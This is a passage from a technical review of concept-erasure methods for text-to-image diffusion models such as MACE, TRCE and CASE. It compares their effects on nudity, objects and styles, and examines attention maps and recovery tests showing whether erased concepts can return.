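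Even copies of the end-of-text token aren't fully interchangeable. In the STEDiff paper, Zhang and colleagues confirmed that one end-of-text token can produce an image similar to that from the full prompt. They also found that later end-of-text embeddings were progressively less similar to the first, and that similarity fell much faster for "a man riding a bicycle and a woman walking a dog" than for either half of that sentence. A method that edits only the first end-of-text embedding depends on the others being similar to it, which is a safer assumption for short prompts than for complicated ones.

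### Remapping the end-of-text embeddings

The first stage of TRCE edits only the first end-of-text embedding. It uses the same kind of equation as MACE's refinement, but with different embeddings. MACE maps the embedding of "hills" in a prompt about an airplane to the embedding of "hills" in the same prompt with the airplane replaced by the sky. TRCE maps the first end-of-text embedding of a prompt about nudity to that of the same prompt changed to describe a person wearing clothes. Neither method remaps the name of the erased concept in these steps.

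MACE's remedy works on the words after the name, which are present in "Bill Clinton in an official photo" but not in "a portrait of Bill Clinton". TRCE's remedy applies to both prompts because it remaps the end-of-text token, which always comes after the name.

To build its equation, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o list 20 synonyms for the target and put each one into 15 sentence templates, which they took from MACE. They tested the edited models on 931 prompts from I2P with the tag "sexual" and on four sets of adversarial prompts, which automated searches had found to produce nudity. The FID here compares the edited model's images with the original model's, so a lower figure means less change to ordinary pictures:

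| Model | Nudity from I2P prompts | Nudity from adversarial prompts, average | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 34.7% | 70.1% | – | 30.97 |
| Remapping keywords only | 22.8% | 53.1% | 11.32 | 30.71 |
| Remapping the end-of-text embedding only | 5.1% | 9.8% | 11.94 | 30.69 |
| Remapping both | 6.3% | 10.3% | 12.34 | 30.35 |
| MACE | 7.1% | 10.0% | 17.44 | 28.84 |
| TRCE, both stages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 12.08 | 30.71 |

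Editing the end-of-text embedding instead of the keywords cut nudity in images generated from I2P prompts by more than three-quarters, with almost no additional change to ordinary images. This is the best evidence that the end-of-text embeddings are a major route by which prompts produce nudity in Stable Diffusion v1.4, because the comparison uses measured rates and changes only which tokens are edited.

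TRCE's first stage blocks nudity about as well as the whole of MACE and changes ordinary pictures less. The difference in ordinary pictures became much wider when Chen and colleagues erased seven categories of harmful content at once. MACE's FID rose to 56.33 and its CLIP score fell to 21.66, which suggests serious damage, while TRCE's first stage stayed at 12.07 and 30.43. Chen and colleagues ran MACE's official code, but MACE's developers might have chosen better settings for this task.

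MACE's result is still surprisingly good for a method that doesn't deliberately treat the padding. The reason may be its refinement, its attention loss or the general damage to its images, but the comparison can't separate them. Chen and colleagues also didn't combine their remapping with an attention suppression loss, a combination that would close both of the routes in Li and colleagues' table on glasses.

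TRCE may be less effective when a prompt names the target. Chen and colleagues designed it for harmful concepts that prompts imply without using a keyword. If a prompt says "naked", the first stage doesn't directly remap that word's key and value. Their test on artists gives some idea of what happens when the name is present. After both stages, GPT-4o still identified Van Gogh's style in 20 per cent of images from prompts for it, compared with 95 per cent before. Its identification rate for other artists fell from 95 to 85 per cent. These figures are rough because the test used only 20 prompts per artist.

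The second stage, which brings the rates down to about one per cent, trains the self-attention layers and the query matrices to steer the early denoising steps away from nudity. It works poorly by itself, leaving nudity in 13.9 per cent of images from I2P prompts.

TRCE's remapping also depends on the variety of its training prompts. With one synonym instead of 20, the adversarial prompts succeeded 57.4 per cent of the time instead of 9.8. With one template instead of 15, they succeeded 50.9 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues normalised the equation so that extra prompts didn't make the edit stronger. The end-of-text embedding evidently varies a good deal with how a prompt asks for nudity, and the edit has to cover many phrasings before it works on new ones.

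### Paraphrases

A model can still draw an erased concept if the edit misses part of the concept's name. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) attributes Unified Concept Editing's poor results on golf balls to its official code, which edits only the last token of the name. Changing "ball" to "sphere" leaves the model with something like "golf sphere", and it often still draws a golf ball. When the edit covered the whole name, recognition of golf balls fell from 12 to 2 per cent. An attention suppression loss avoids this mistake because it covers every token of the name.

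Concepts can also leak through prompts that don't name them. *TEA* (2026), which introduces another erasure method, makes safe prompts by deleting the unsafe word, so "naked woman standing at the beach" becomes "woman standing at the beach". But deletion doesn't always produce a clearly safe prompt. "A woman taking a bath" is still associated with nudity, although none of its words is objectionable. Suppressing "woman" or "bath" would ruin harmless pictures, so a token-based loss has no good token to target.

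One response is to train on more varied prompts. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) argues that a keyword is too narrow to represent a concept, and reports that varied prompts improved a GPT-based erasure score for celebrities by roughly half. This agrees with the effect of synonyms and templates in TRCE. However, *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) lists paraphrases among the ways weakly erased concepts return.

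*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (May 2026) states that paraphrases that don't name the concept "consistently bypass" edits calculated from text embeddings with a formula. It proposes PURE, a method that looks for the concept in the output of the cross-attention layers instead.

That output includes the combined contribution of the name, the neighbouring words and the padding, so there is no need to decide in advance which token carries the concept.

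Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) call their method CASE in the current version of *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*. They first tested whether attention outputs generalise better than text embeddings. From the same six short prompts, they extracted the main directions of the text embeddings and of the attention outputs, then trained a simple classifier on each to recognise the concept. On new, more natural prompts, the classifier that used attention outputs found about five times as many of the prompts that expressed the concept as the one that used text embeddings.

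CASE uses the directions to edit the key and value matrices of each layer:

W_K ← E W_K,  W_V ← E W_V,  with E = I − P_F(I − P_R)

P_F projects a vector onto the directions of the target concept, and P_R projects it onto those of the concepts to keep. The edit takes the part of each key or value outside the kept concepts' directions, projects it onto the target's directions, and subtracts the result from the original key or value. It acts on every token, including the padding. The argument is more convincing for the values than for the keys, because the attention outputs consist of values. Keys come from a different matrix, and the target's directions may be different there.

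Moon and colleagues tested ten concepts on the varied prompts of the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of images that show the target, and the second measures how well the model still draws other concepts. CURE is an earlier method that, like CASE, removes directions with a formula, but takes them from text embeddings:

| Category | Unedited | MACE | Unified Concept Editing | CURE | CASE |
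|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles | 65.5 / 63.6 | 18.9 / 45.4 | 37.2 / 14.0 | 42.7 / 58.7 | 20.7 / 60.1 |
| Characters | 85.5 / 66.3 | 2.9 / 33.7 | 1.1 / 48.2 | 46.3 / 58.3 | 7.7 / 59.8 |
| Celebrities | 68.5 / 62.1 | 0.1 / 34.1 | 0.2 / 47.4 | 48.2 / 58.9 | 10.2 / 60.7 |
| Nudity | 37.7 / 60.9 | 6.0 / 13.3 | 19.6 / 57.1 | 26.3 / 57.4 | 1.6 / 40.2 |

The word "consistently" in the original claim is too strong for these results. With varied prompts, between 26 and 48 per cent of images still showed the target after erasure with CURE. But Unified Concept Editing, which also works from text embeddings, blocked characters and celebrities almost completely. The newer abstract makes the more cautious claim that text embeddings "may not fully capture" how a concept is expressed.

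CASE lets through more styles, characters and celebrities than MACE. It does better only on nudity, for which its developers built the edit from 50 I2P prompts instead of six short ones. But it does much less damage to other concepts. The comparison with CURE is more informative about where a concept is located, since the two methods remove directions in a similar way and differ mainly in where they find them. Taking the directions from the attention outputs, as CASE does, at least halved the percentage of images showing the target in every category.

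Most of these prompts vary the sentence around a concept and can still contain its name, which helps explain why MACE does so well on celebrities. Descriptions that leave out the name, such as those in *EMMA*, are a harder test.

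## Attention maps after erasure: where the attention goes

If an attention suppression loss works as intended, the target tokens' cross-attention maps should be faint after training. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared maps before and after erasure. They tested six methods, including MACE but not Forget-Me-Not. They also built a benchmark, SEE (Side Effect Evaluation), to measure what the edited models generate, and the maps are hard to interpret without the benchmark results.

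### Names with adjectives

SEE combines 79 everyday objects with three sizes, three colours and three materials. Each attribute is optional, so an object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car". Each model generates four images for each of the 5,056 prompts, or 20,224 images in total. CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures check each image for the object.

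If the target is "car", the erase set contains all 64 car prompts, and the preserve set contains the prompts for every other object. CLIP found the requested object in these percentages of images from Stable Diffusion v1.4:

| | Erase set | Preserve set |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.70 | 92.17 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 30.00 | 66.85 |
| RECE | 23.08 | 57.62 |
| MACE | 28.68 | 55.47 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.70 | 54.90 |
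| Erased Stable Diffusion | 32.80 | 53.90 |
| SPM | 34.44 | 53.30 |

RECE changes weights with a formula, as Unified Concept Editing does. SPM adds small adapters, and AdvUnlearn trains the model to withstand adversarial prompts.

MACE's 28.68 per cent is more than three times the 8.49 per cent that Lu and colleagues measured with bare names. Every prompt in the erase set contains the target's name, so descriptions and synonyms can't explain the difference. In one example, MACE and three other methods blocked "a bird" but still drew "a red bird". Saha and colleagues found that the target reappeared more often as they added attributes to the prompt.

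The text encoder may explain this. "Red" comes before "bird", so it changes the embedding of "bird", and an edit that moves the key for "bird" on its own may move the key for "bird" in "red bird" less. The end-of-text embeddings also encode the whole phrase. But the many copies of the end-of-text token in Stable Diffusion v1.4 can't be essential to the effect, because MACE's figures on version 2.1 were almost the same, at 28.05 and 56.13 per cent.

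The results on the preserve set are harder to explain. In SEE, after MACE erased "cup", the model drew a wine glass in 43.30 per cent of images, down from 91.17. In *EMMA*, MACE's models still drew even the most similar objects 79.4 per cent of the time. Part of the gap may be due to settings, since Saha and colleagues ran every method with its defaults, whereas Lu and colleagues had tuned MACE for each object. SEE's prompts or procedure may also be unusually demanding, since all six methods did badly on this set.

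### Vehicles without the word "vehicle"

The objects in SEE are also grouped into 11 categories, such as vehicles, food and furniture. Saha and colleagues erased the name of a category, then prompted the model for its members, with and without attributes. After they used MACE to erase "vehicle", prompts for cars, bicycles and other subclasses still produced vehicles in 91.55 per cent of images, down from 95.65 per cent before the edit. The figure stayed above 80 per cent for seven of the 11 categories and was lowest, at 57.38 per cent, for indoor objects such as books and clocks.

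The prompt "An image of a bicycle" contains no target token, so the edit probably affects it only to the extent that its embeddings resemble those of "vehicle". That resemblance is evidently weaker than the one between "dog" and *EMMA*'s descriptions of a dog, since MACE often blocked objects that were only described.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the user wanted. MACE accepts a list of targets, so someone who wants no vehicles could list cars, bicycles and other vehicles. But a network that generates vehicles in nine out of ten images has clearly kept the ability to do so.

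Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, handle subclasses by detecting more of the words that refer to the target concept. Their program looks up each word of the prompt in WordNet, a dictionary that records which things are kinds of other things. If the target is "mammal", the program identifies "poodle" as a mammal and subtracts the concept from the encoded prompt. An extra rule stops it from treating a baseball bat as an animal. On SEE, evasion through subclasses fell to 10.02 per cent, from 29.54 per cent with Semantic Surgery, the method the program builds on. The program blocks poodles without changing the network's weights, so it removes nothing from the network itself.

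Saha and colleagues also tried erasing all 63 attribute variants of an object, such as "red couch" and "large couch". Erasing them one after another blocked the object better than erasing them all at once, although MACE still drew something like a couch. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' warning that later edits overwrite earlier ones, but every edit here targets a phrase containing "couch", so each round repeats much of the previous one. The comparison covers only the targets, so it doesn't show how much 63 rounds of editing degrade other concepts.

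### The wooden bird

Attribute leakage occurs when a word that describes the erased object changes another object instead. Saha and colleagues tested for it with prompts such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird". After they erased "bench", the model drew a wooden bird, and the attention for "wooden" had moved from the bench to the bird.

The unedited model also makes this mistake. CLIP found the attribute on the wrong object in 35.01 per cent of its images, compared with 58.87 per cent after MACE. The other five methods ranged from 52.14 to 61.09 per cent. The rate depends heavily on the kind of attribute:

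| Attribute on the preserved object | Unedited model | MACE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 55.3% | 71.3% | 16.0 points |
| Colour | 20.4% | 49.7% | 29.3 points |
| Material | 30.2% | 55.9% | 25.7 points |

Saha and colleagues conclude that size leaks most. Size does have the highest final leakage rates, but MACE increased leakage most for colour. Size is also hard to judge from a picture, which may be why CLIP classified so many objects as wrongly "large" or "small" before any edit.

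Leakage of attributes onto preserved objects may be a general result of removing a noun from a prompt and leaving its adjective. An attention suppression loss could cause leakage through the softmax, because some of the weight that "bench" loses goes to "wooden" and "bird", but methods without such a loss leak about as much. Dai and colleagues report that Semantic Surgery, which changes only the encoded prompt, puts attributes on preserved objects about 1.4 times as often as weight-editing methods do. A better baseline than the unedited model would be the same model with the embedding of "bench" deleted.

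A missing noun can't be the whole explanation, though. After MACE erased "couch", CLIP still detected a large couch in 63.33 per cent of images from one set of prompts, and a large donut in 80.87 per cent, up from 32.01 per cent before erasure. At least 44 per cent of the images must have passed both checks, so "large" affected the donut even when the couch was still there.

### Scattered maps and concentrated maps

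Saha and colleagues then looked at the attention maps of the target tokens. Attention to the target's name stayed concentrated when erasure succeeded, but was scattered over irrelevant regions, such as the background, when erasure failed and the horse or couch was still in the picture. Among four of the methods (Unified Concept Editing, RECE, MACE and SPM), those whose targets survived more often also had a higher attention spread. RECE had low values for both.

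The pattern is the reverse of what happens in unedited models. Marioriyad, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem in Text-to-image Diffusion*, studied prompts that name two objects, one of which Stable Diffusion v1.4 often leaves out. Objects were more likely to appear if their names had strong, concentrated maps:

| | Object appears | Object is missing |
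|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | Concentrated map | Scattered map |
| Edited model | Scattered map | Concentrated map |

Even in the unedited model, spread was a fairly weak guide. The overlap between the two objects' maps predicted missing objects better.

A concentrated map after successful erasure is surprising if erasure means low attention, but spread and total attention are different quantities. Marioriyad and colleagues measure attention intensity as the average weight over all image positions. For spread, they first divide the map by its sum, so that the weights add up to one:

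P_i = A_i / Σ_k A_k

Spread = Σ_i P_i ‖x_i − x̄‖², with x̄ = Σ_i P_i x_i

Here A_i is the token's weight at position i, x_i gives the coordinates of that position, and x̄ is the map's centre of mass. The division removes all information about the attention's strength. Saha and colleagues give no formula for their "normalized attention spread", but they cite this work for the pattern in unedited models.

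An invented three-by-three map shows the difference:

| Weights of the target token | Average weight | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in the middle, 0.05 at the other eight positions | 0.111 | 0.60 |
| All nine weights cut to a tenth | 0.011 | 0.60 |
| Only the middle weight cut, to 0.05 | 0.050 | 1.33 |

In the second row, the token has lost nine-tenths of its attention, but the spread of that attention hasn't changed. A faint map can therefore count as concentrated, and it can also look concentrated if a program rescales its colours before displaying it.

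The third row is closer to what MACE's masked loss favours, because lowering only the weights on the object should flatten the map. Forget-Me-Not's squared loss also favours flatter maps. By this reasoning, successful attention suppression should increase the spread. MACE's loss doesn't guarantee this, since moving a key changes the weights everywhere, but the concentrated maps in the successful examples are still unexpected from the formula alone.

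Saha and colleagues regard low attention spread as part of ideal erasure. That makes sense for words whose objects should survive. For the target's own name, an attention suppression loss is meant to reduce total attention, and how the remaining attention is spread matters much less.

The scattered maps are more informative about removal. If a horse appears while attention to "horse" is spread over the background, the horse's shape probably came from outside that word's map. The end-of-text embeddings could supply it, as they did when Li and colleagues deleted the word "glasses". Maps for the end-of-text tokens in the same images would help test this explanation.

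### When the name gets a new meaning

A map can also stay concentrated because the word now refers to something else. *SPARE* (Mola, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to draw a garbage truck when the prompt asks for a gas pump. The "gas pump" token attended to the pump before training and to the truck afterwards, and its map followed the truck more closely as training went on.

The training compares noise predictions and has no attention loss, so the name can keep a strong attention map even when it no longer produces its original object. This could explain some of the concentrated maps in SEE, particularly for methods that replace the target with another concept. The explanation fits MACE less well, because MACE's refinement remaps the surrounding words and does not give the name a new meaning.

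Mola and colleagues' result also shows a problem with comparing finished maps. The queries come from the image, so once a truck has replaced the gas pump, the two maps describe different pictures, and a changed map may be a consequence of the new picture rather than its cause. Mola and colleagues partly avoid this by looking at the first denoising step, when the image is still noise, and find that the maps already differ. They infer that the altered cross-attention is the main cause of the new behaviour. The early difference makes that plausible, but confirming it would require restoring the old maps in the edited model and checking whether the pump returned.

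### Why the correlation doesn't show cause

The same problem affects the correlation in SEE. Scattered attention might let the target survive, or the target's presence might change the attention map by changing the queries. A poorly fitted edit might also cause both the scattering and the survival, by disturbing the name's key while leaving the model other ways to generate the target.

Comparing methods can't distinguish these explanations. RECE and SPM differ in which weights they change, how strongly they change them and what they put in the target's place, and any of these could affect both erasure and spread. Four methods also provide few independent comparisons. The unedited model doesn't follow the trend. It has low spread but almost no erasure, so concentrated attention alone isn't enough to keep an object out of a picture.

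A more direct test would use a single erasure method. Researchers could save noisy images of a horse, run the original and edited networks on the same images, and compare the attention maps, so that differences between pictures would not affect the comparison. To test causation, they could then vary the attention to "horse" in the edited network and count how often a horse appears.

### Measuring the total

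Such a test should report total attention as well as spread. *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?* (2026), by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (not the Forget-Me-Not group), uses a suitable measure, which adds up the weights on the target tokens at each image position, then averages over positions, layers, heads and denoising steps.

That study puts a request such as "Please forget anything about Vincent van Gogh" in front of a prompt for a picture of him, without editing any weights. Across ten concepts, average attention to the target tokens fell by only about 0.004, and the similarity between the images and the target hardly changed. This is consistent with a concept persisting as long as its name still receives attention, but the reduction was too small to show what a large one would do.

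Even the total can mislead, because it averages over many attention heads. *SACE* (2026), which concerns a different type of image generator, reports an average weight of 0.045 on the word "nude" in a prompt for a nude girl. That average covers 1,120 heads, most of which serve other functions, while the heads that respond to meaning reached about 0.8. If an edit reduced the weight on "nude" to zero in all but 20 of the 1,120 heads and left those 20 at 0.8, the average would fall to 0.014, less than a third of the original, even though 20 heads would still attend strongly to the word.

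## Recovery tests: whether the concept can be drawn without its name

Attention maps can't show whether a network could still draw the concept from something other than its name. Recovery tests check this by giving the network another input, such as a learned embedding, part of a picture, or a picture that the original model has partly generated. Much of the evidence comes from *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, by Kevin Lu and colleagues, a different group from the one that developed MACE.

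### Avoiding a concept and removing it

Kevin Lu and colleagues describe two ways an edit can keep a concept out of an image. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt steers the model toward something else, but the model can still generate the concept. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes less likely to generate the concept even without a prompt.

Bayes' rule shows how the two differ:

p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)

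Here p(x) is the probability that the model generates image x without a prompt, and p(c | x) measures how well the image fits prompt c. In classifier-free guidance, the prediction for the empty prompt corresponds to p(x), and the difference between the predictions for c and for the empty prompt corresponds to p(c | x). Avoidance changes p(c | x), while removal lowers p(x) for every image of the target.

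Suppose the original model draws a French horn in one of every 10,000 images it generates without a prompt. The prompt "French horn" normally makes horns far more common. Avoidance stops the prompt from doing so but leaves the unprompted rate at one in 10,000. Complete removal brings that rate to zero, and then no prompt can raise it, because p(x) is a factor in the probability of an image under any prompt.

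Real networks follow this rule only roughly. The same network makes both predictions, but an edit can make them inconsistent. A model might never draw a horn from an empty prompt but still draw one from some unusual embedding. Requiring that no input produce a horn is therefore stricter than requiring a low probability without a prompt. Counting horns in unprompted images would also be impractical, because they are rare even before the edit.

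An attention suppression loss only requires the model to avoid a concept, although training may do more than that. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) suggests testing whether small changes to the model bring the concept back, which they shouldn't if the edit eliminated it.

### Three recovery tests

The first test runs textual inversion on the edited model. A classifier then checks new images generated from the learned embedding, a step the Memorization Score leaves out. Successful recovery means the edited network could already draw something the classifier accepts as the target.

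The second test, inpainting, gives the edited model a picture of the target with a blank square in the middle, which the model has to fill in. In Kevin Lu and colleagues' version, the picture is 512 pixels wide and the square is 225 pixels wide, so the square covers about 19 per cent of the picture.

In the third test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, which leaves a very noisy picture with a rough layout, and the edited model finishes the image. Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) had already used this kind of test in *Unlearning or Concealment?* on five erasure methods, though not on Forget-Me-Not or MACE. They concluded that the methods mostly separate a concept from its prompts, which they call concealment rather than forgetting.

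Inpainting and image finishing don't require searching for a special embedding. Kevin Lu and colleagues kept the original prompt, which included the target's name. But the edited models rarely drew the target from its name alone, so any large increase in recognition must depend on the picture they received.

### Results for seven methods

Kevin Lu and colleagues erased ten objects, such as a church, a parachute and a golf ball, and three artists' styles, using seven methods. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier's first guess was the erased object, for five of those methods. The last row gives the same measure for concepts that the edit was supposed to leave alone:

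| | ESD-x | ESD-u | Unified Concept Editing | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's name | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Textual inversion | 65.9 | 31.8 | 71.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Finishing after 5 steps | 37.8 | 32.5 | 42.7 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Finishing after 10 steps | 54.8 | 36.9 | 62.1 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
| Unrelated concepts | 71.3 | 70.4 | 75.0 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

ESD-x is the version of Erased Stable Diffusion that trains only the cross-attention layers. It passes the usual test, with the erased object recognisable in 3.6 per cent of images generated from its name. Textual inversion raises this to 65.9 per cent, not far below the 71.3 per cent for unrelated concepts, which suggests that for these objects the edit mostly blocked the name and left the model able to draw them.

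Finishing an image gives the edited model less help, because it receives only a noisy image started by the original model. ESD-x still produced a recognisable target in 37.8 per cent of images when the original model had run the first 5 steps, and in 54.8 per cent when it had run 10. These results are partly due to the original model, which drew more of the picture in the second case. Ideally, the comparison would include a model that had never seen the object, to show how well any competent network can complete it from the same start.

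STEREO, a method designed to resist adversarial prompts, shows why one recovery test isn't enough. Textual inversion recovered the target in only 6.3 per cent of STEREO's images, but the target appeared in 21.2 per cent when the model finished a picture after 10 steps.

Kevin Lu and colleagues also tried adding extra random noise at each denoising step. With ESD-x, this produced a recognisable target in 30.7 per cent of cases, compared with 20.4 per cent for a standard sampler that already adds some noise. The result overstates how often the concept appears by chance, because they generated 24 images for each prompt and kept the one that CLIP scored as closest to the target.

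Another approach is to search for the starting noise. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) found that, for every picture of an erased concept in its test set, the edited models could closely reproduce the picture from suitable noise. This alone is weak evidence that a model retains the concept, because the noise can carry much of the information about the picture. The study therefore measured how likely such noise was to occur under random sampling. In some cases it was likely enough to suggest that the methods had erased the concept only "via a text proxy". The published version adds that many starting noises can lead to the same picture, so complete erasure may be intractable.

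### Why the inpainting scores are too high

| | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target recognised after inpainting | 77.7% | 69.1% | 68.5% | 61.7% |
| CLIP score of the filled square | 29.5 | 26.8 | 23.9 | 24.8 |

Judging by the percentages, all the methods appear to fail. Gradient ascent scores 61.7 per cent here, although its models almost never produced the target in the other tests. The scores are probably high because four-fifths of the picture comes from the original model. A classifier that sees the whole picture can recognise a church from its towers and roof, even if the square in the middle is badly painted.

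To avoid this problem, Kevin Lu and colleagues computed the CLIP scores only on the filled square. These scores are lower for all the edited models than for the original, so the edits affected what the models painted. But the scores can't be converted into a recognition rate, and a square from the middle of a church may be hard to identify even in the original photograph. Classifying the same pictures with the square left blank would show how much of the 69.1 per cent for ESD-x comes from the surroundings.

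### What gradient ascent removes and damages

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights so that the network gets worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the target. Afterwards, the classifier recognised the target in 0.6 per cent of images generated from its name and 0.6 per cent of those generated after textual inversion. When the erased model finished images begun by the original model, the classifier recognised the target in 1.1 per cent of them if the original had run 5 steps and 3.2 per cent if it had run 10.

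This looks much more like removal, but the models drew unrelated concepts recognisably in only 52.2 per cent of images, about 19 percentage points less than with ESD-x. Kevin Lu and colleagues had already limited training to 60 steps, and to 10 for two of the objects, because longer runs damage the model.

Most of the drop in recovery seems specific to the target, although general damage could also lower the scores, since a network that draws everything badly will also draw the target badly. If gradient ascent had weakened the target only as much as it weakened unrelated concepts, the 65.9 per cent that textual inversion recovered from ESD-x would fall to about 48 per cent, but the actual figure was 0.6 per cent. However, textual inversion may also work less well in a damaged network.

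Even the gradient-ascent models may not have removed the concept completely. Adversarial prompts found by search brought the target back in 6.5 per cent of their images, ten times the rate with textual inversion.

### What this implies for Forget-Me-Not and MACE

Kevin Lu and colleagues report no recovery results for Forget-Me-Not or MACE. They mention, without giving figures, that MACE behaves differently under visual tests and adversarial prompts. Their tests therefore provide evidence about attention suppression only by analogy with other methods.

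The analogy is closest for MACE, which, like Unified Concept Editing, changes only the matrices that carry text into the network. Textual inversion recovered the erased objects in roughly two-thirds of images or more, both for Unified Concept Editing and for ESD-x, which trains only cross-attention.

The losses differ, however, in ways that could make recovery easier or harder. ESD-x trains the network to steer away from the target when the prompt names it, so during image finishing it steers away from what the partial picture shows. A network that merely ignores the name would do this less and might finish the picture more often. But MACE also changes the co-existing words and blocks many descriptions of an object, so fewer embeddings may bring the object back.

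Forget-Me-Not is harder to classify because training only the cross-attention layers probably gives a result like ESD-x's, while training the whole U-Net might give one closer to gradient ascent's.

Pham and colleagues also tested Forget-Me-Not directly. Learned embeddings raised recognition of erased objects from 3.9 to 44.6 per cent and of two erased actors from 0.3 to 47.0 per cent, so nearly half the images showed something the edit had appeared to delete. The failures in the other images don't prove removal, because the search may have missed a suitable embedding or the erasure training may have damaged the model more widely.

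### How a shape can survive without its word

Self-attention offers one explanation for the image-finishing results. Suppose the original model runs ten steps for a picture of a parachute, until the noisy grid contains the faint outline of a canopy, and the edited model then takes over. In its self-attention layers, a position on the left edge of the canopy produces a query that matches the keys of other canopy positions, so that position receives their values. Convolutions also combine information from neighbouring positions.

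The network then predicts the noise using image features that already represent the canopy. If it treats the outline as part of the picture, subtracting the predicted noise makes the outline clearer, and the next step starts from stronger evidence of a parachute. None of this requires attention to the word "parachute".

Structure forms before detail, as *Concept Corrector* (2025) also points out, so a partial image can contain the shape of an object long before anyone could recognise it. Yi and colleagues found that deleting the prompt for the last 20 of 50 steps barely changed the picture, which confirms that an unedited network can continue an image without a prompt. But their network had already completed 30 steps with the prompt, far more than the 5 or 10 in the recovery tests.

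The image-finishing scores are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. The edited network still receives a prompt, and the prompt's end-of-text embeddings may contain traces of the target. A visible canopy also changes the queries, which might then match those embeddings better than queries from pure noise would. In that case, cross-attention would help restore the parachute. Giving the edited model an empty prompt when it takes over would test this.

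Kevin Lu and colleagues compared two versions of Erased Stable Diffusion, training both for 200 steps at the same learning rate. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which read the text, while ESD-u changes only the other layers. Textual inversion recovered the target in 65.9 per cent of images from ESD-x and 31.8 per cent from ESD-u, so training the layers that don't read the text made the target harder to recover. The two versions drew unrelated concepts about equally well in this test.

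Starting from 10 steps by the original model instead of 5 also raised ESD-x's score more, by 17 points compared with about 4 for ESD-u. We would expect this difference if ESD-u had weakened the layers that carry a partial shape forward. But those layers include convolutions as well as self-attention, and the comparison doesn't show which of them matters. More than a third of the pictures ESD-u finished still contained the target, so training the image layers doesn't guarantee removal.

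### TRCE's second stage

TRCE intervenes on self-attention more directly, in its second stage. Chen and colleagues trained only the self-attention layers and the query matrices because these process the image, and because they wanted this stage to depend less on the prompt's wording.

The original network first runs prompts for nudity, and the program saves noisy images from the first half of the denoising steps. For each saved image z_t, the original network then makes three predictions: one with the empty prompt ∅, one with the unsafe prompt c_m, and one with a safe counterpart c_s, such as a prompt for a person wearing clothes. The program combines them into two exaggerated predictions:

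f_unsafe = ε(z_t, ∅) + β[ε(z_t, c_m) − ε(z_t, ∅)]

f_safe = ε(z_t, ∅) + β[ε(z_t, c_s) − ε(z_t, ∅)]

With β = 15, the two point strongly towards nudity and towards clothing. Training then minimises

L_erase = E max(‖ε_new(z_t, c) − f_safe‖² − ‖ε_new(z_t, c) − f_unsafe‖² + m, 0)

where ε_new is the network in training and m is a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero once the new prediction is closer to the safe one than to the unsafe one by at least that margin. A second term keeps the network's predictions close to the original's on images generated without a prompt.

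The prompt c in this loss can be either the unsafe prompt or the empty one. With an empty prompt, the only trace of nudity is in the partial image, and the network still has to learn to steer away from it. The image-finishing test presents almost the same situation. An attention suppression loss can't train the network for this situation because an empty prompt contains no target tokens.

On its own, the second stage reduced the average success rate of adversarial prompts from 70.1 to 36.2 per cent, without changing any key or value matrix in the cross-attention layers. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining nudity to the prompt, which can still introduce sexual content in later steps even if the early steps have gone in a safe direction.

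The second stage therefore works best as a supplement to the first. When Chen and colleagues made the first stage gentler to protect other concepts, adversarial prompts succeeded 13.5 per cent of the time, and adding the second stage reduced this to 2.4 per cent. The term that preserves unprompted images limits the second stage's effect. Without that term, adversarial success fell to 0.3 per cent, but ordinary pictures changed more, with an FID of 14.64 instead of 12.08.

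These results show that weights on the image side can help block a concept, but they don't isolate the effect of self-attention. TRCE trains the query matrices at the same time, and the changed queries can reduce attention to the words in the prompt. Chen and colleagues' main ablations vary the loss terms and the strength of the first stage, not the choice of layers. Training only self-attention would separate the two effects.

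The TRCE tests also start from a prompt and pure noise, so they don't show whether a learned embedding could recover the concept or whether the model would complete a partial image of it. The image-completion test would be especially informative because TRCE's second stage trains on similar noisy images. It would show whether the network has learned to steer denoising away from the concept when its shape is already in the image.
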